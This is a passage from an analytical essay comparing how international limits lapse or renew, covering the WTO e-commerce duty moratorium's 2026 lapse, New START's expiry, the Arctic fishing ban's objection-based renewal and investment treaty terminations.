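By the Abu Dhabi conference of 2024, Brazil had joined the opponents of the ban. Fifty-eight members, including China, the EU's 27 countries and Japan, argued for continuing it. South Centre describes four draft options. Two kept the ban until the next conference, one with a review and the other with an explicit expiry. The other two would end it. A decision that members "agree to terminate" the ban would have needed consensus, and South Centre points out that the ban would then have continued until everyone agreed to stop. The opponents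 were better off with a text that didn't mention the ban, because it would then have expired on the date set in 2022.

With minutes to spare, ministers agreed on the version with an expiry. The WTO's *Work Programme on Electronic Commerce* (2024) continued the ban until the next conference or 31 March 2026, "whichever is earlier", and added that it "will expire on that date". The opponents also got a promise of more evidence on the ban's effects and a reference to "digital industrialization", a phrase African governments had sought since 2017. IISD's *Online Tariffs* said the ban was renewed "seemingly for the last time".

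Even with the new date, the ban needed consensus to survive, as it always had, and members could still agree on another date. But a delayed conference could no longer extend the ban, and nobody could now argue that it would continue without a decision.

### Yaoundé, March 2026

In November 2025, ahead of the next conference in Cameroon's capital, the United States proposed replacing the renewals with a permanent ban. It later gathered 24 co-sponsors. Their text defined transmissions to include the content transmitted. Brazil, and separately a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, proposed the usual extension, until the following conference. India and South Africa wanted the ban to expire as scheduled.

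Kamina Johnson Smith, a Jamaican minister, led the search for a compromise. IISD reports that her draft offered a choice of extensions ranging from four to six years. The United States had wanted a permanent ban but offered to accept an extension to 31 December 2030, with a review after four years. This is probably why some reports call its offer a four-year extension and others a five-year one. India and South Africa stopped insisting that the ban expire, while Brazil continued to support a two-year extension.

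Barloon (2026), who represents the United States at the WTO, says in *WTO General Council Meeting* that Washington was prepared in return to accept new language on the digital divide and technical assistance, and to extend the TRIPS moratorium for as long as the duty ban. Washington also applied pressure. A diplomat quoted in Zawya's *WTO suffers fresh blow after reform push hits wall in Cameroon* said that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, made delegates "uncomfortable" by suggesting that refusal would have "natural consequences". A US official said Greer meant only that the WTO would matter less. Goh (2026), in *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*, reports that the United States apparently told African governments it would extend their trade preferences only if they accepted a permanent ban. This claim needs better support, because Goh relies on unnamed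 participants and writes for a campaigning group hostile to the American position.

The talks were due to finish at 1 pm on 29 March but were still going near midnight, when many ministers had already left for the airport. Early the next morning the chair closed the conference, saying in the summary reprinted in *MC14 Reactions* (2026) that "we ran out of time". Members sent the question to Geneva. Both moratoria lapsed. According to the WTO's director-general, this happened at the end of the month, but IEP Bocconi's *What the Failed WTO Meeting in Yaoundé Revealed About its Future* dates the end of the duty ban to the opening of the conference.

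### Who ended it?

Greer's office responded the same day. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) stated that 164 members had agreed to extend the ban to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey had blocked the extension.

The two names are right, but the figure of 164 may overstate the agreement. It is the whole membership minus two, so it seems to count every government that did not object as one that agreed, including the developing countries that, according to Firstpost, quietly favoured a shorter extension. Some governments' ministers may have already left. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) quotes a later paper in which Cameroon, the host, complained that the "vast majority" of ministers go home before the decisions begin.

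The American account also omits the offer of a two-year extension. Greer complained that members could not agree to extend the ban "for longer than two years", which Brazil was refusing to do. A two-year extension might have failed too, since India, Bangladesh and Colombia wanted any extension tied to the TRIPS moratorium. But the United States preferred to let the ban lapse rather than extend it for two years, and Brazil preferred a lapse to an extension of nearly five. Under a consensus rule, a disagreement between two governments over the length of an extension can end a limit that nearly everyone wants to keep.

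Goh reports that Brazil gave three reasons for objecting: a five-year extension would break with the practice of two-year renewals, nobody had defined "electronic transmission", and a long ban would limit developing countries' options. DW reports instead that Brazil was protesting over a separate dispute about agriculture. Keith Rockwell, a former WTO director quoted by GDN Online, also thinks Brazil was offering its support for the ban in exchange for farm concessions, and that this failed because Washington no longer cared enough about the WTO.

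These explanations are largely compatible. Brazil had proposed the shorter extension before the conference and held to it for months afterwards, so its objection to the length was probably sincere. But a two-year term also helps a country that wants something else, because the other side soon has to ask for another renewal. This gives the country leverage only while the other side needs the renewal, and by March 2026 the United States already had no-duty commitments from nearly all its major trading partners.

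Turkey's complaint was more technical. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that it wanted to know what a transmission was, given that customs duties fall on goods, and whether the ban would also cover internal taxes. It also objected that the text had not been properly discussed in Geneva. Nobody had answered these questions by May, when Turkey told the General Council that it would "not stand in the way" of the proposed extension, evidently because it did not think they justified letting the ban lapse.

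### After the lapse

There is no sign that any member has imposed duties on electronic transmissions since the ban expired. Jose, writing in July 2026, treats them as a future possibility and expects practical obstacles to delay them for some time. Indonesia, the one country with a customs category ready for such duties, has promised the United States that it will abolish the category.

Governments that wanted the ban have replaced it with agreements among themselves. On 28 March, before the conference ended, 66 members (67 by later counts) with about 70 per cent of world trade agreed to start applying an Agreement on Electronic Commerce provisionally. Its parties promise not to charge one another duties on either signal or content, and Jose expects the promise to be permanent. The United States did not join and organised its own pact. Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce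 duties* (2026) counted 23 signatories in early April, and the commitment took effect on 8 May. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, lists 25 by September, counting the EU as one.

So the members that held out for a short, narrow ban now face two broad bans with no end date, though neither binds them. Businesses have lost a WTO-wide rule, and the head of the International Chamber of Commerce, quoted by Nation Thailand, said of the American pact that "no one should pretend this is a substitute" for one.

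The consensus rule has also obstructed efforts to rebuild the ban. The 67 members want their agreement inside the WTO's legal framework, which requires every member's consent. The General Council failed to reach consensus on this in 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), but the director-general has still agreed to act as the agreement's depositary. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) covers the objections in July, and its *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that the United States and the EU were still arguing about the agreement in October.

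The United States kept its 2030 offer on the original ban open until the General Council met in May. *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (Geneva Watch, 2026) reports that Turkey accepted the offer at that meeting but Brazil did not. The United States then declared that the offer was closed and that the TRIPS moratorium had ended with it. In September, Kanth described Brazil as the only member still insisting on two years, and noted confusion over whether the United States might now accept that term. The General Council met again on 5 and 6 October but made no decision on the ban (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

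Brazil can keep the longer ban from returning by continuing to withhold its agreement. If the 1998 declaration had kept the ban in force until members agreed by consensus to end it, Brazil would have had to persuade the other 165 members, including the United States.

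## New START: a two-party limit with one permitted extension

New START needed the agreement of only two governments, compared with 166 for the WTO ban at its last renewal point, but it also ended, on 5 February 2026. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), the treaty's expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

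### Ten years, then at most five more

New START's ten-year term began on 5 February 2011, when the treaty entered into force. Under Article XIV, either government could raise the question of an extension, and the two then had to consider it together. Neither had to agree to one, and if neither raised the matter, the limits ended with the term.

New START allows extension for "a period of no more than five years". The text doesn't include the word "once", but both sides took it to mean a single extension. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference the day after the expiry that the treaty "could not legally be further extended" (DiNanno, 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*). The Russian state news agency TASS also describes a single extension. The 1991 START treaty, an earlier limit on the same weapons, had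 expressly allowed successive five-year extensions, so New START's negotiators probably left that option out on purpose.

DiNanno was right about Article XIV, but Article XV let the two governments amend the treaty. At any time before February 2026, they could have rewritten the duration clause to permit a second extension. However, an amendment had to go through the same ratification process as the treaty itself. That process had taken ten months in 2010 and 2011, with more than 20 Senate hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, only six votes more than the two-thirds majority it needed.

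Extending New START once was much easier than replacing it, because the Senate had already approved the option to extend as part of the treaty. Once the two governments had used that option, a president who wanted to keep the limits legally binding needed the Senate's approval as well as Russia's agreement.

### Extended with two days to spare

The Obama administration briefly considered an extension before leaving office but never raised it with Russia, according to the 2020 edition of the Congressional Research Service's report. The first Trump administration refused to extend the treaty without preconditions that Moscow found unacceptable, according to a story by the Russian state broadcaster RT, preserved by News Sniffer. Putin had meanwhile proposed a one-year extension. The Moscow Times (2021) reported on 15 January 2021, three weeks before the deadline, that the two sides still needed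 to reach agreement.

Joe Biden took office on 20 January, and Putin signed a bill approving a five-year extension later that month. The two governments completed the agreement on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired. Finke dates the renewal to a month before expiry, but the Congressional Research Service and the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* date it to 3 February.

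Both presidents wanted the extension and agreed to it even though their governments were on very bad terms. The day before the extension, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, demanded that Russia free the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Biden had also ordered American intelligence agencies to investigate Russian election meddling and a large hacking operation, The Moscow Times reported.

If New START's ten-year term had ended three weeks earlier, with Trump still in office, the treaty would probably have expired in 2021. An expire-unless-renewed clause makes a limit depend heavily on who is in government at the renewal point, and when a treaty has only two parties, one change of president can decide whether the limit continues.

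### Suspension without withdrawal

Inspectors stopped visiting nuclear sites in 2020 because of the pandemic and never returned. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The following month Russia stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces and giving notice of missile tests, as Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*.

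The treaty allowed withdrawal, which would have ended the limits for both sides after three months, but it had no provision for suspension. By suspending instead of withdrawing, Russia could refuse inspections while still promising to respect the caps, and the United States remained bound by them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* interprets the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine.

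Each side could still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, which inspectors had checked. The American findings for 2024 reflected that gap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for parts of the year. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the government nonetheless had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale.

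### An offer to continue for a year

On 22 September 2025 Putin said that Russia would keep to the main numerical limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. His offer did not include verification. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump rejected the offer in a social media post that called for a new treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that he called New START a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated".

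The administration's main objection was that the treaty left out China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. DiNanno said that extending New START would not have benefited the United States even if the law had allowed it. So the cap on extensions probably did not decide the outcome in 2026, since Trump could also have refused a second extension if the treaty had permitted one. But the cap removed the easiest thing for Russia to propose, leaving a voluntary promise that the United States could ignore without formally rejecting an extension.

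A third option may have existed briefly. The news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, notes that Trump's announcement came later the same day. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, then said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The objection is odd because Putin's own offer would have continued the limits without a treaty. Peskov may have meant that both governments would have to commit publicly.

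### What the two sides have done since

By late November 2026 there was no clear public evidence that either country had gone well above the old limits. A small increase would be hard to detect, since the two sides no longer exchange data or allow inspections. Experts cited by Fox News estimate that each has about 1,700 warheads deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. That figure isn't comparable with the treaty's cap of 1,550, because the treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

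Both countries have taken steps that would make an increase easier. On 3 March the US Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile carrying two unarmed re-entry vehicles, the casings that hold warheads, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*. The test bears on whether the air force could put more warheads on its land-based missiles, though it was not a deployment.

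Russia may have started to deploy the Sarmat, a missile that can reportedly carry up to 15 warheads. CafeF's *Phương Tây giật mình* relays this assessment from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which based it on satellite images from June. The Sarmat replaces Soviet-era missiles, and New START allowed replacement, so its deployment would not by itself show that Russia had abandoned the limits.

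Talks have made little progress. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington was refusing dialogue under current conditions. On 16 November RIA Novosti reported that the US ambassador to NATO had raised the possibility of a treaty covering all the nuclear powers. Three days later Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told Interfax that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with the United States alone or with China as well.

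### The SALT I precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union had informally extended an arms agreement almost 50 years earlier. Their Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), roughly froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea. It was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. When it expired in October 1977, the negotiators had not finished the replacement, SALT II.

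Shortly beforehand, each government had announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the Interim Agreement while talks continued, as long as the other showed the same restraint. These were parallel political statements, so neither side had to ratify anything. The two governments signed SALT II in 1979. It never entered into force, but both broadly observed its limits until 1986, when the Reagan administration abandoned them.

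Like the 1977 statements, Putin's 2025 offer was voluntary and conditional on the other side's restraint. But in 1977 both governments made the promise while negotiating a treaty that would make it unnecessary. In 2026 only Russia had made the offer, and no treaty negotiations were under way.

### What carries a limit past its legal end

Three things could each have kept the 1972 limits going. Both governments wanted SALT II, both could check compliance by counting launchers from satellites, and neither badly needed more launchers, because the Interim Agreement let them expand their arsenals by putting more warheads on each missile, which they were doing. Since all three were present, this case alone can't show which mattered most.

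The years after Russia's suspension are more informative about verification. Inspections and data exchanges had stopped, yet Russia seems to have stayed near the limits for three years, so on-site checks were not essential in the short run. This is only a partial test, because the caps had not yet expired and the United States could still detect any large build-up by satellite.

Verification may matter more for renewal than for day-to-day restraint. Once inspections stopped, Russia had no good way to answer an accusation that it had slightly exceeded the cap, and Trump could call the treaty "grossly violated" without having to defend a precise count. A government that already dislikes a limit can use such doubt as a reason not to extend it.

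Russia seems to have shown restraint mainly because it had no reason to build. russianforces' *Life after New START* predicted that Russia would keep to the limits for at least a year whatever the United States did, because it did not need more warheads and keeping to the limits would make it look responsible. It predicted that the United States would add warheads. American officials have a reason to do so, because they want to deter China's growing arsenal as well as Russia's, and the treaty fixed the size of the US force when China's arsenal was much smaller.

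If this is right, a limit is most likely to outlast its treaty when it barely restrains anyone. The limit on customs duties for downloads is similar, since governments have so far found those duties impractical to collect. A limit on something a government badly wants would be a harder test, and neither SALT I nor New START is a good example of such a limit surviving on promises alone.

Even mutual restraint may be unstable, because both countries keep warheads in storage that New START did not count and could load some onto existing missiles. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, warned senators that Russia could get ahead in a race to do so if Washington ignored Putin's offer. Without a treaty, neither side has to give three months' notice before it starts loading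 warheads.

### Why two parties are different

Either party could prevent New START's renewal by refusing to agree. Even with a different duration clause, either party could still have ended the treaty alone, as long as it also allowed withdrawal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed alongside the Interim Agreement in 1972, had unlimited duration, but Finke recounts that the United States ended it by withdrawing in 2002. If the treaty had had more parties, the others could have continued it without the United States.

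The default outcome still affects who has to act. Trump called New START a bad deal but did not withdraw from it in either term. Withdrawing would have required him to give formal notice and justify it, whereas he could let the treaty expire just by declining an extension. This suggests that some governments will tolerate an existing limit that they would not agree to renew, though in his second term the approaching expiry also gave Trump little reason to withdraw.

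If New START had had the same withdrawal clause but no expiry date, it might have lasted beyond February 2026, though perhaps not for long. The Bush administration withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences that the treaty prohibited, and a later administration that wanted more warheads could have withdrawn from New START. The cap on extensions was also reasonable because it forced the two governments to reconsider limits written for 2010 instead of carrying them forward indefinitely. The risk was that they would reach the final deadline without having negotiated a replacement.

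A third country's buildup can also undermine a limit between two countries, as it could with a US–China limit on AI. But adding that country to the treaty gives another government the power to refuse renewal. Under the assumptions of the ten-party example, where each party has a 0.9 chance of favouring continuation, adding a third party lowers the chance of renewal by consensus from 0.81 to 0.73. The United States wants China in the next nuclear treaty, while Russia wants Britain and France. With all five countries, the chance would fall to 0.59.

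## Central Arctic fishing and other agreements that renew unless someone objects

New START could continue only if two governments agreed to extend it. The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement renews automatically unless one of its ten parties objects. Five of them have waters surrounding the area: Canada, Norway, Russia, the United States and Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands). The other five are China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

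These parties have barred their vessels from commercial fishing in about 2.8 million square kilometres of international waters around the North Pole. Nobody has ever fished there commercially, because until recently ice covered the area all year. By 2017 up to 40 per cent of it was open water for part of the year, according to ArcticToday's *Negotiators reach deal to ban commercial fishing in international Arctic waters*.

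### Closing a fishery before it opens

American and Russian officials had seen what could happen without a ban. In the 1980s foreign fleets began trawling for pollock in the "Donut Hole", an area of international water in the middle of the Bering Sea. Calderwood and Ulmer (2023) report in *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium* that the catch rose to more than 1.4 million tons in 1989 and fell to about 10,000 in 1992. American fisheries managers had called for a moratorium in 1988, while catches were still good, but other governments were unwilling. Six governments agreed to one in 1994. By 2007 the stock was still at about 12 per cent of its 1988 peak.

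Calderwood and Ulmer conclude that governments find it much easier to restrict a fishery before it exists. The Arctic ban required no fleet to stop work. Russian fisheries officials were at first reluctant to negotiate because they doubted that fish would ever move that far north in commercial numbers, but Russia later became the first party to ratify.

The distant fishing powers had different reasons to join. David Balton, the American diplomat who chaired the talks, said they expected a viable fishery one day and wanted to help manage it (ArcticToday, *A US diplomat who's long worked on Arctic issues leaves*). China, Japan and South Korea also wanted recognition in Arctic affairs. They are only observers at the Arctic Council, the region's main intergovernmental forum, but are full parties to this agreement.

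### What Article 13 requires of an objector

Under Article 13, any party can stop an extension by objecting, and it doesn't have to give a reason. The EU counts as one party, so its 27 members share a single objection, while any state that later joins by invitation gets its own.

The agreement took effect on 25 June 2021, so its first 16 years end in June 2037. A government can object by letter until about 25 December 2036, or in person at the last meeting before the agreement expires. The parties must meet at least every two years, but Balton (2026), in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working*, says they have met every year since 2022, including in Brussels on 16 and 17 June 2026. If they also meet in mid-June in 2037, a government could object about a week before the agreement expires. A party that only wants to leave must give six months' notice, so the others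 could get less warning of the agreement ending than of one party leaving.

If the parties have by then agreed on a new body to manage fishing, Article 13 requires them to arrange an effective transition to it. If they haven't, no specific rules replace the ban. Article 14, in the text published by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, recognises only that the parties would still have their general duties to cooperate under the law of the sea. ArcticToday reported that fishing could begin after 16 years only if scientists had gathered enough information for a management plan, but Article 13 contains no such condition, so one objection ends the ban even if scientists haven't gathered that information.

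If the agreement lapsed in 2037, the five coastal states might still keep most vessels out. Vylegzhanin, Young and Berkman (2020) considered what would happen if it never entered into force. They thought the coastal states could fall back on their July 2015 declaration, in which they agreed to keep their own vessels from unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Ships from elsewhere would also struggle to work so far north without a coastal state's ports and rescue services. Both points would also apply after a lapse, though the declaration is not legally binding and doesn't cover other countries' vessels.

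Ending the ban is easier than replacing it with regulated fishing, because a single party can prevent an extension by objecting. At their meetings the parties consider whether the stocks could support a sustainable fishery and whether to start negotiating a body to manage one. They decide these questions by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. (An existing commission for the north-east Atlantic could adopt fishing rules for the part of the area under its authority.) A government frustrated by years of blocked proposals could therefore threaten to object to the next extension. If it only wanted to fish, it would do better to withdraw, so an objection is probably more useful as a threat to make the others negotiate.

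### Why the negotiators settled on this clause

The 16-year term was a compromise. According to Balton, in *The Arctic Fisheries Agreement Enters into Force*, the five coastal states wanted a longer ban. The others, particularly the Asian governments and the EU, had fleets looking for new waters and wanted a shorter one. Balton does not say how many years either side first asked for.

Other questions seem to have been harder to settle than duration. In late 2016, Balton's list of key points still under discussion included exploratory fishing, the conditions for starting talks on a management body, and how the parties would take decisions, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Negotiations for a Central Arctic Fisheries Accord Advance* (2016). High North News' *US fisheries diplomat "hopeful" of Arctic moratorium* reported that the only issue left before the final round in November 2017 was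 the "trigger mechanism", a set of conditions that would have to hold before fishing could begin.

The final text has no automatic trigger. The parties review the science and decide by consensus, and the ban has a separate first end date in 2037. That date lets distant fishing states end the ban themselves, when they would otherwise have had to win over every coastal state. The coastal states accepted that risk but got a ban that continues if nobody objects. This explanation is an inference from the text and the two sides' interests, but it fits Balton's description of a compromise.

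Greenpeace urged Arctic states to support a permanent sanctuary instead of either version. Its spokesman told High North News that an agreement that left fishing "on the table" was not enough.

### One objection is still enough

As in the ten-party example, a single party can stop the renewal, just as it could if renewal required consensus. The only difference is that an opponent of the Arctic ban would have to object instead of just withholding its agreement.

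In practice that difference could be small. Under the agreement, the parties are to discuss its duration at their meetings "when appropriate", and the last meeting before June 2037 is an obvious time. If the chair asks whether anyone objects to an extension, a reluctant government will be in much the same position as Brazil or Turkey in Yaoundé.

The renewal clause matters more if a meeting fails. Failed meetings twice caused the WTO's duty ban to lapse before 2026. If the Arctic parties quarrelled over Ukraine or Greenland and cancelled their last meeting before the fishing ban was due to expire, the ban would continue unless a party had objected in writing in time.

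The parties have already missed one deadline without the agreement ending. It required them to adopt rules for exploratory fishing, meaning small catches to test whether a fishery could be sustainable, by June 2024, three years after it entered into force. The Maritime Executive's *Nations Push Back the Timeline for Arctic Fishing Rules* reported a delay, and in June 2026 Balton described the parties as still developing the rules. Automatic renewal helps a group that runs late on its work, because the limit stays in force in the meantime.

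### The first test, in 2037

The agreement has not yet reached a renewal point, so its survival so far is not evidence of how well the renewal clause works. Attendance is more encouraging. Russian experts have taken part in every meeting since 2022, while the Arctic Council has cut back its work since the invasion of Ukraine.

Whether anyone objects in 2037 will probably depend on whether there are fish worth catching. Vylegzhanin and colleagues report that many fisheries scientists think commercial stocks are unlikely to appear in the foreseeable future. If so, an objector would gain little by ending the ban. But Calderwood and Ulmer note that pollock are moving north and that Russia was preparing to open a commercial pollock harvest in the Chukchi Sea, north of the Bering Strait. Russia also plans to rely more heavily on Arctic resources, including fish.

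By 2037 the condition that made the ban easy to agree on could therefore be gone. The parties would be renewing a restriction on a fishery that some of them wanted to start, as in the Donut Hole, and any one of them could block renewal. Better fishing prospects would make the ban more necessary but also make an objection more likely.

### The same 16 years with the opposite default

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, also has a 16-year term. Article 34.7, quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog post *How Exactly Will the New NAFTA's Sunset Clause Work?*, ends the agreement then "unless each Party confirms it wishes to continue". In either agreement, one party can block an extension. But if no government acts, the trade agreement expires in 2036, while the fishing ban renews in 2037.

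To reduce the risk of an accidental lapse, the U.S.-Mexico-Canada trade agreement schedules the three governments' first joint review early, after six years. If all three agree to extend the agreement, a new 16-year term begins. If one does not, they hold a review every year for the rest of the current term, so the government that declined has about ten years to change its mind. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S.-Mexico-Canada (AKA the New NAFTA) Trade Deal* (2018) calls the provision "completely unnecessary", since governments can review a trade agreement whenever they like, and says expiry is unlikely.

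That criticism does not account for bargaining power. The United States first asked for the trade agreement to expire after five years unless renewed, and Canada and Mexico resisted. A scheduled review lets a dissatisfied government withhold its confirmation without announcing that it is leaving. The Arctic clause gives such a government nothing comparable until shortly before 2037. The trade agreement's early reviews also give businesses and governments years of warning, while an Arctic objection could come with almost none.

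### The Genocide Convention

The Genocide Convention of 1948, an older agreement that renews automatically, obliges states to prevent and punish genocide. It took effect in January 1951 for an initial ten years. Under Article XIV, it then continues for successive five-year periods among the parties that have not denounced it at least six months before the current period ends. It has been renewed 14 times, most recently in January 2026. More than 150 states belong, and none has denounced it.

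This record is a poor guide to whether the Arctic ban will last, because a denunciation frees only the government that makes it. Under Article XV, the convention would end for everyone only if denunciations reduced the number of parties below 16. It would still be in force if a hundred governments left. If the Arctic agreement worked this way, an objector would be freed from its own obligations and the other nine parties would remain bound.

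Inertia may be one reason no state has denounced the Genocide Convention, but leaving also brings few benefits. The International Court of Justice said in 1951 that the principles behind the convention bind states even without a treaty, so a government that left would still be forbidden to commit genocide. It would mainly avoid future lawsuits under the convention, and several states, including the United States and China, had already excluded those through reservations when they joined.

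Myanmar had a stronger reason than most states to consider leaving, because The Gambia sued it under the convention in 2019 over its treatment of the Rohingya minority. It still stayed in at the renewal points of 2021 and 2026. Leaving would not have stopped the existing case and would have looked like an admission of guilt. Myanmar's government had surely not forgotten about the convention, so inertia alone doesn't explain its decision to stay, but that decision is hardly evidence of enthusiasm for the convention.

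### Labour conventions and the ten-year window

Conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, usually let a government denounce, or leave, them only at intervals. It can leave during the year after a convention has been in force for ten years. If it doesn't, it is bound for another ten years and then gets another one-year window. As with the Genocide Convention, the other members remain bound when one leaves.

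Governments have used these windows when they had a clear reason to. A 1948 convention barred women from night work in industry, and the ban continued by default for decades. In July 1991 the European Court of Justice ruled that France could not ban night work for women while allowing it for men. Because the convention conflicted with European law, France and several other European governments denounced it shortly before its window closed in February 1992.

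A similar convention from 1935 barred women from underground work in mines. Austria could have denounced it during a window that opened in May 1997, a few years after accepting European equality rules, but did not. The European Commission took Austria to court over its ban, but the judges held in 2005 that the conflict with European law had not been clear enough in 1997 to oblige Austria to denounce the convention. Austria could keep the ban in its own law until the next window opened in May 2007, because the convention still required it.

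Between those windows, the convention bound Austria whether or not its government still wanted the ban. A count of conventions that have rolled over would include years like these, when the government could not leave. Nor is every denunciation a rejection. A government that ratifies a revised convention on the same subject often denounces the old one automatically, so some exits on the ILO's register are moves to a newer convention.

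### India, Indonesia and the investment treaties

Bilateral investment treaties are a better test, because there are thousands of them and either party can usually end a treaty for both. Each government promises to treat the other's investors fairly, and most of the treaties let an investor sue the host government before an international tribunal. Their duration clauses vary. A 1998 treaty between Bangladesh and Japan runs for ten years and then continues until either side ends it, which it can do at any time with a year's notice. Another of Bangladesh's treaties renews for five years at a time unless a party gives notice at least a year before the current period ends. A government that missed the September 2018 deadline could not leave until September 2024.

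Negotiators sometimes preferred such fixed periods because an "indefinite" treaty might end sooner. In talks with Italy, Hong Kong offered its standard text, which had no end date but allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. The Italians thought a long definite period would give investors more confidence. The two sides agreed on 15 years, followed by automatic ten-year renewals, and either side could leave only at the end of a period.

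Most governments have long let their investment treaties renew automatically. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, governments have ended more than 500 investment treaties, while more than 2,000 bilateral ones remain in force. In many of those 500 cases, the two governments agreed to end or replace the treaty, so the number that one side ended alone is smaller.

India shows how quickly the pattern can change. It signed its first investment treaty in 1994 and then dozens more. In 2011 a tribunal ordered it to compensate White Industries, an Australian mining company, because Indian courts had delayed the company's case for years. Other foreign investors, including the telephone company Vodafone, then brought or threatened much larger claims. India wrote a new model treaty that gave investors fewer rights, and by 2017 it had sent termination notices to nearly 60 countries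 whose treaties had passed their initial terms. It asked roughly 25 other governments, whose treaties were still in their initial terms, to sign joint statements narrowing the treaties' meaning.

Indonesia began earlier. In March 2014 the Dutch embassy in Jakarta announced that Indonesia would let its treaty with the Netherlands end on 1 July 2015, when the current period ran out, and intended to end all 67 of its investment treaties. Indonesia was then defending a claim for more than $1 billion by Churchill Mining, a British company. It later ended more than 20 of the treaties. Both countries have since signed new investment treaties, so they objected mainly to the old terms, not to protecting foreign investors.

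These cases suggest that many of the earlier renewals reflected inattention more than support. India's treaties with dozens of countries contained the same broad promises before and after 2011, but the government reviewed them only once the promises had become expensive. After it did, the need to give notice did not keep the treaties in force for long. India took about five years, much of it spent on the new model treaty, and then ended treaties in bulk.

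This can't show that the 2,000 surviving treaties are still in force because of neglect. Some governments have faced large claims and kept their treaties anyway, perhaps because they want to attract investors or protect their own companies abroad. A renewal is good evidence of support only if the government knew what the treaty cost it and could have left. Most renewals of investment treaties probably don't meet these conditions, because no investor had sued and the relevant ministry had little reason to check when the treaty would renew.

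Like an investment treaty under which nobody has yet sued, the Arctic ban has imposed almost no burden on its parties, so they have had little reason to examine it. But ten governments with fishing ministries and regular meetings are much less likely to forget that the ban comes up for renewal in 2037 than India was to overlook one of its many investment treaties.

### Protection that continues after termination

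Most investment treaties contain a *survival clause*, which continues to protect investments made before the treaty ended, often for 10 or 15 years. Canada's model treaty, for example, lets either government terminate on 12 months' notice but protects existing investments for another 15 years. When Indonesia ended its treaty with the Netherlands in 2015, Dutch investments already in the country kept their protection until 2030.

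Tacit renewal and survival clauses both continue an obligation without a new decision, so they are easy to confuse. Tacit renewal extends the whole treaty, including for future investors, unless a government gives notice. A survival clause takes effect when a government's notice ends the treaty. It covers only investments made while the treaty was in force and lasts for a fixed time, and neither government can stop it alone.

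The two governments can try together to stop a treaty's survival clause from taking effect. In May 2020, 23 EU members signed an agreement to end about 130 investment treaties among themselves, after the European Court of Justice had found in 2018 that arbitration under such a treaty conflicted with EU law. They also declared that the survival clauses would have no effect, including those in treaties they had already terminated.

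Survival clauses protect people who spent money relying on a promise, since an investor cannot easily move a mine or a power station when a government changes its mind. The Arctic agreement has no such clause, so if the fishing ban lapsed, a government that had held its fleet back for 16 years would have no further protection against fishing by the other parties.

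## Whaling and Antarctic mining: bans that only a large majority can end

One objection could end the Arctic fishing ban for all ten parties in 2037. Ending the ban on commercial whaling takes three quarters of the votes in the International Whaling Commission, which the ban's determined opponents have failed to win in 40 years. Lifting the ban on mining in Antarctica would take even broader agreement, though no government has yet wanted to mine there enough to try to lift the ban.

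### A pause for assessment

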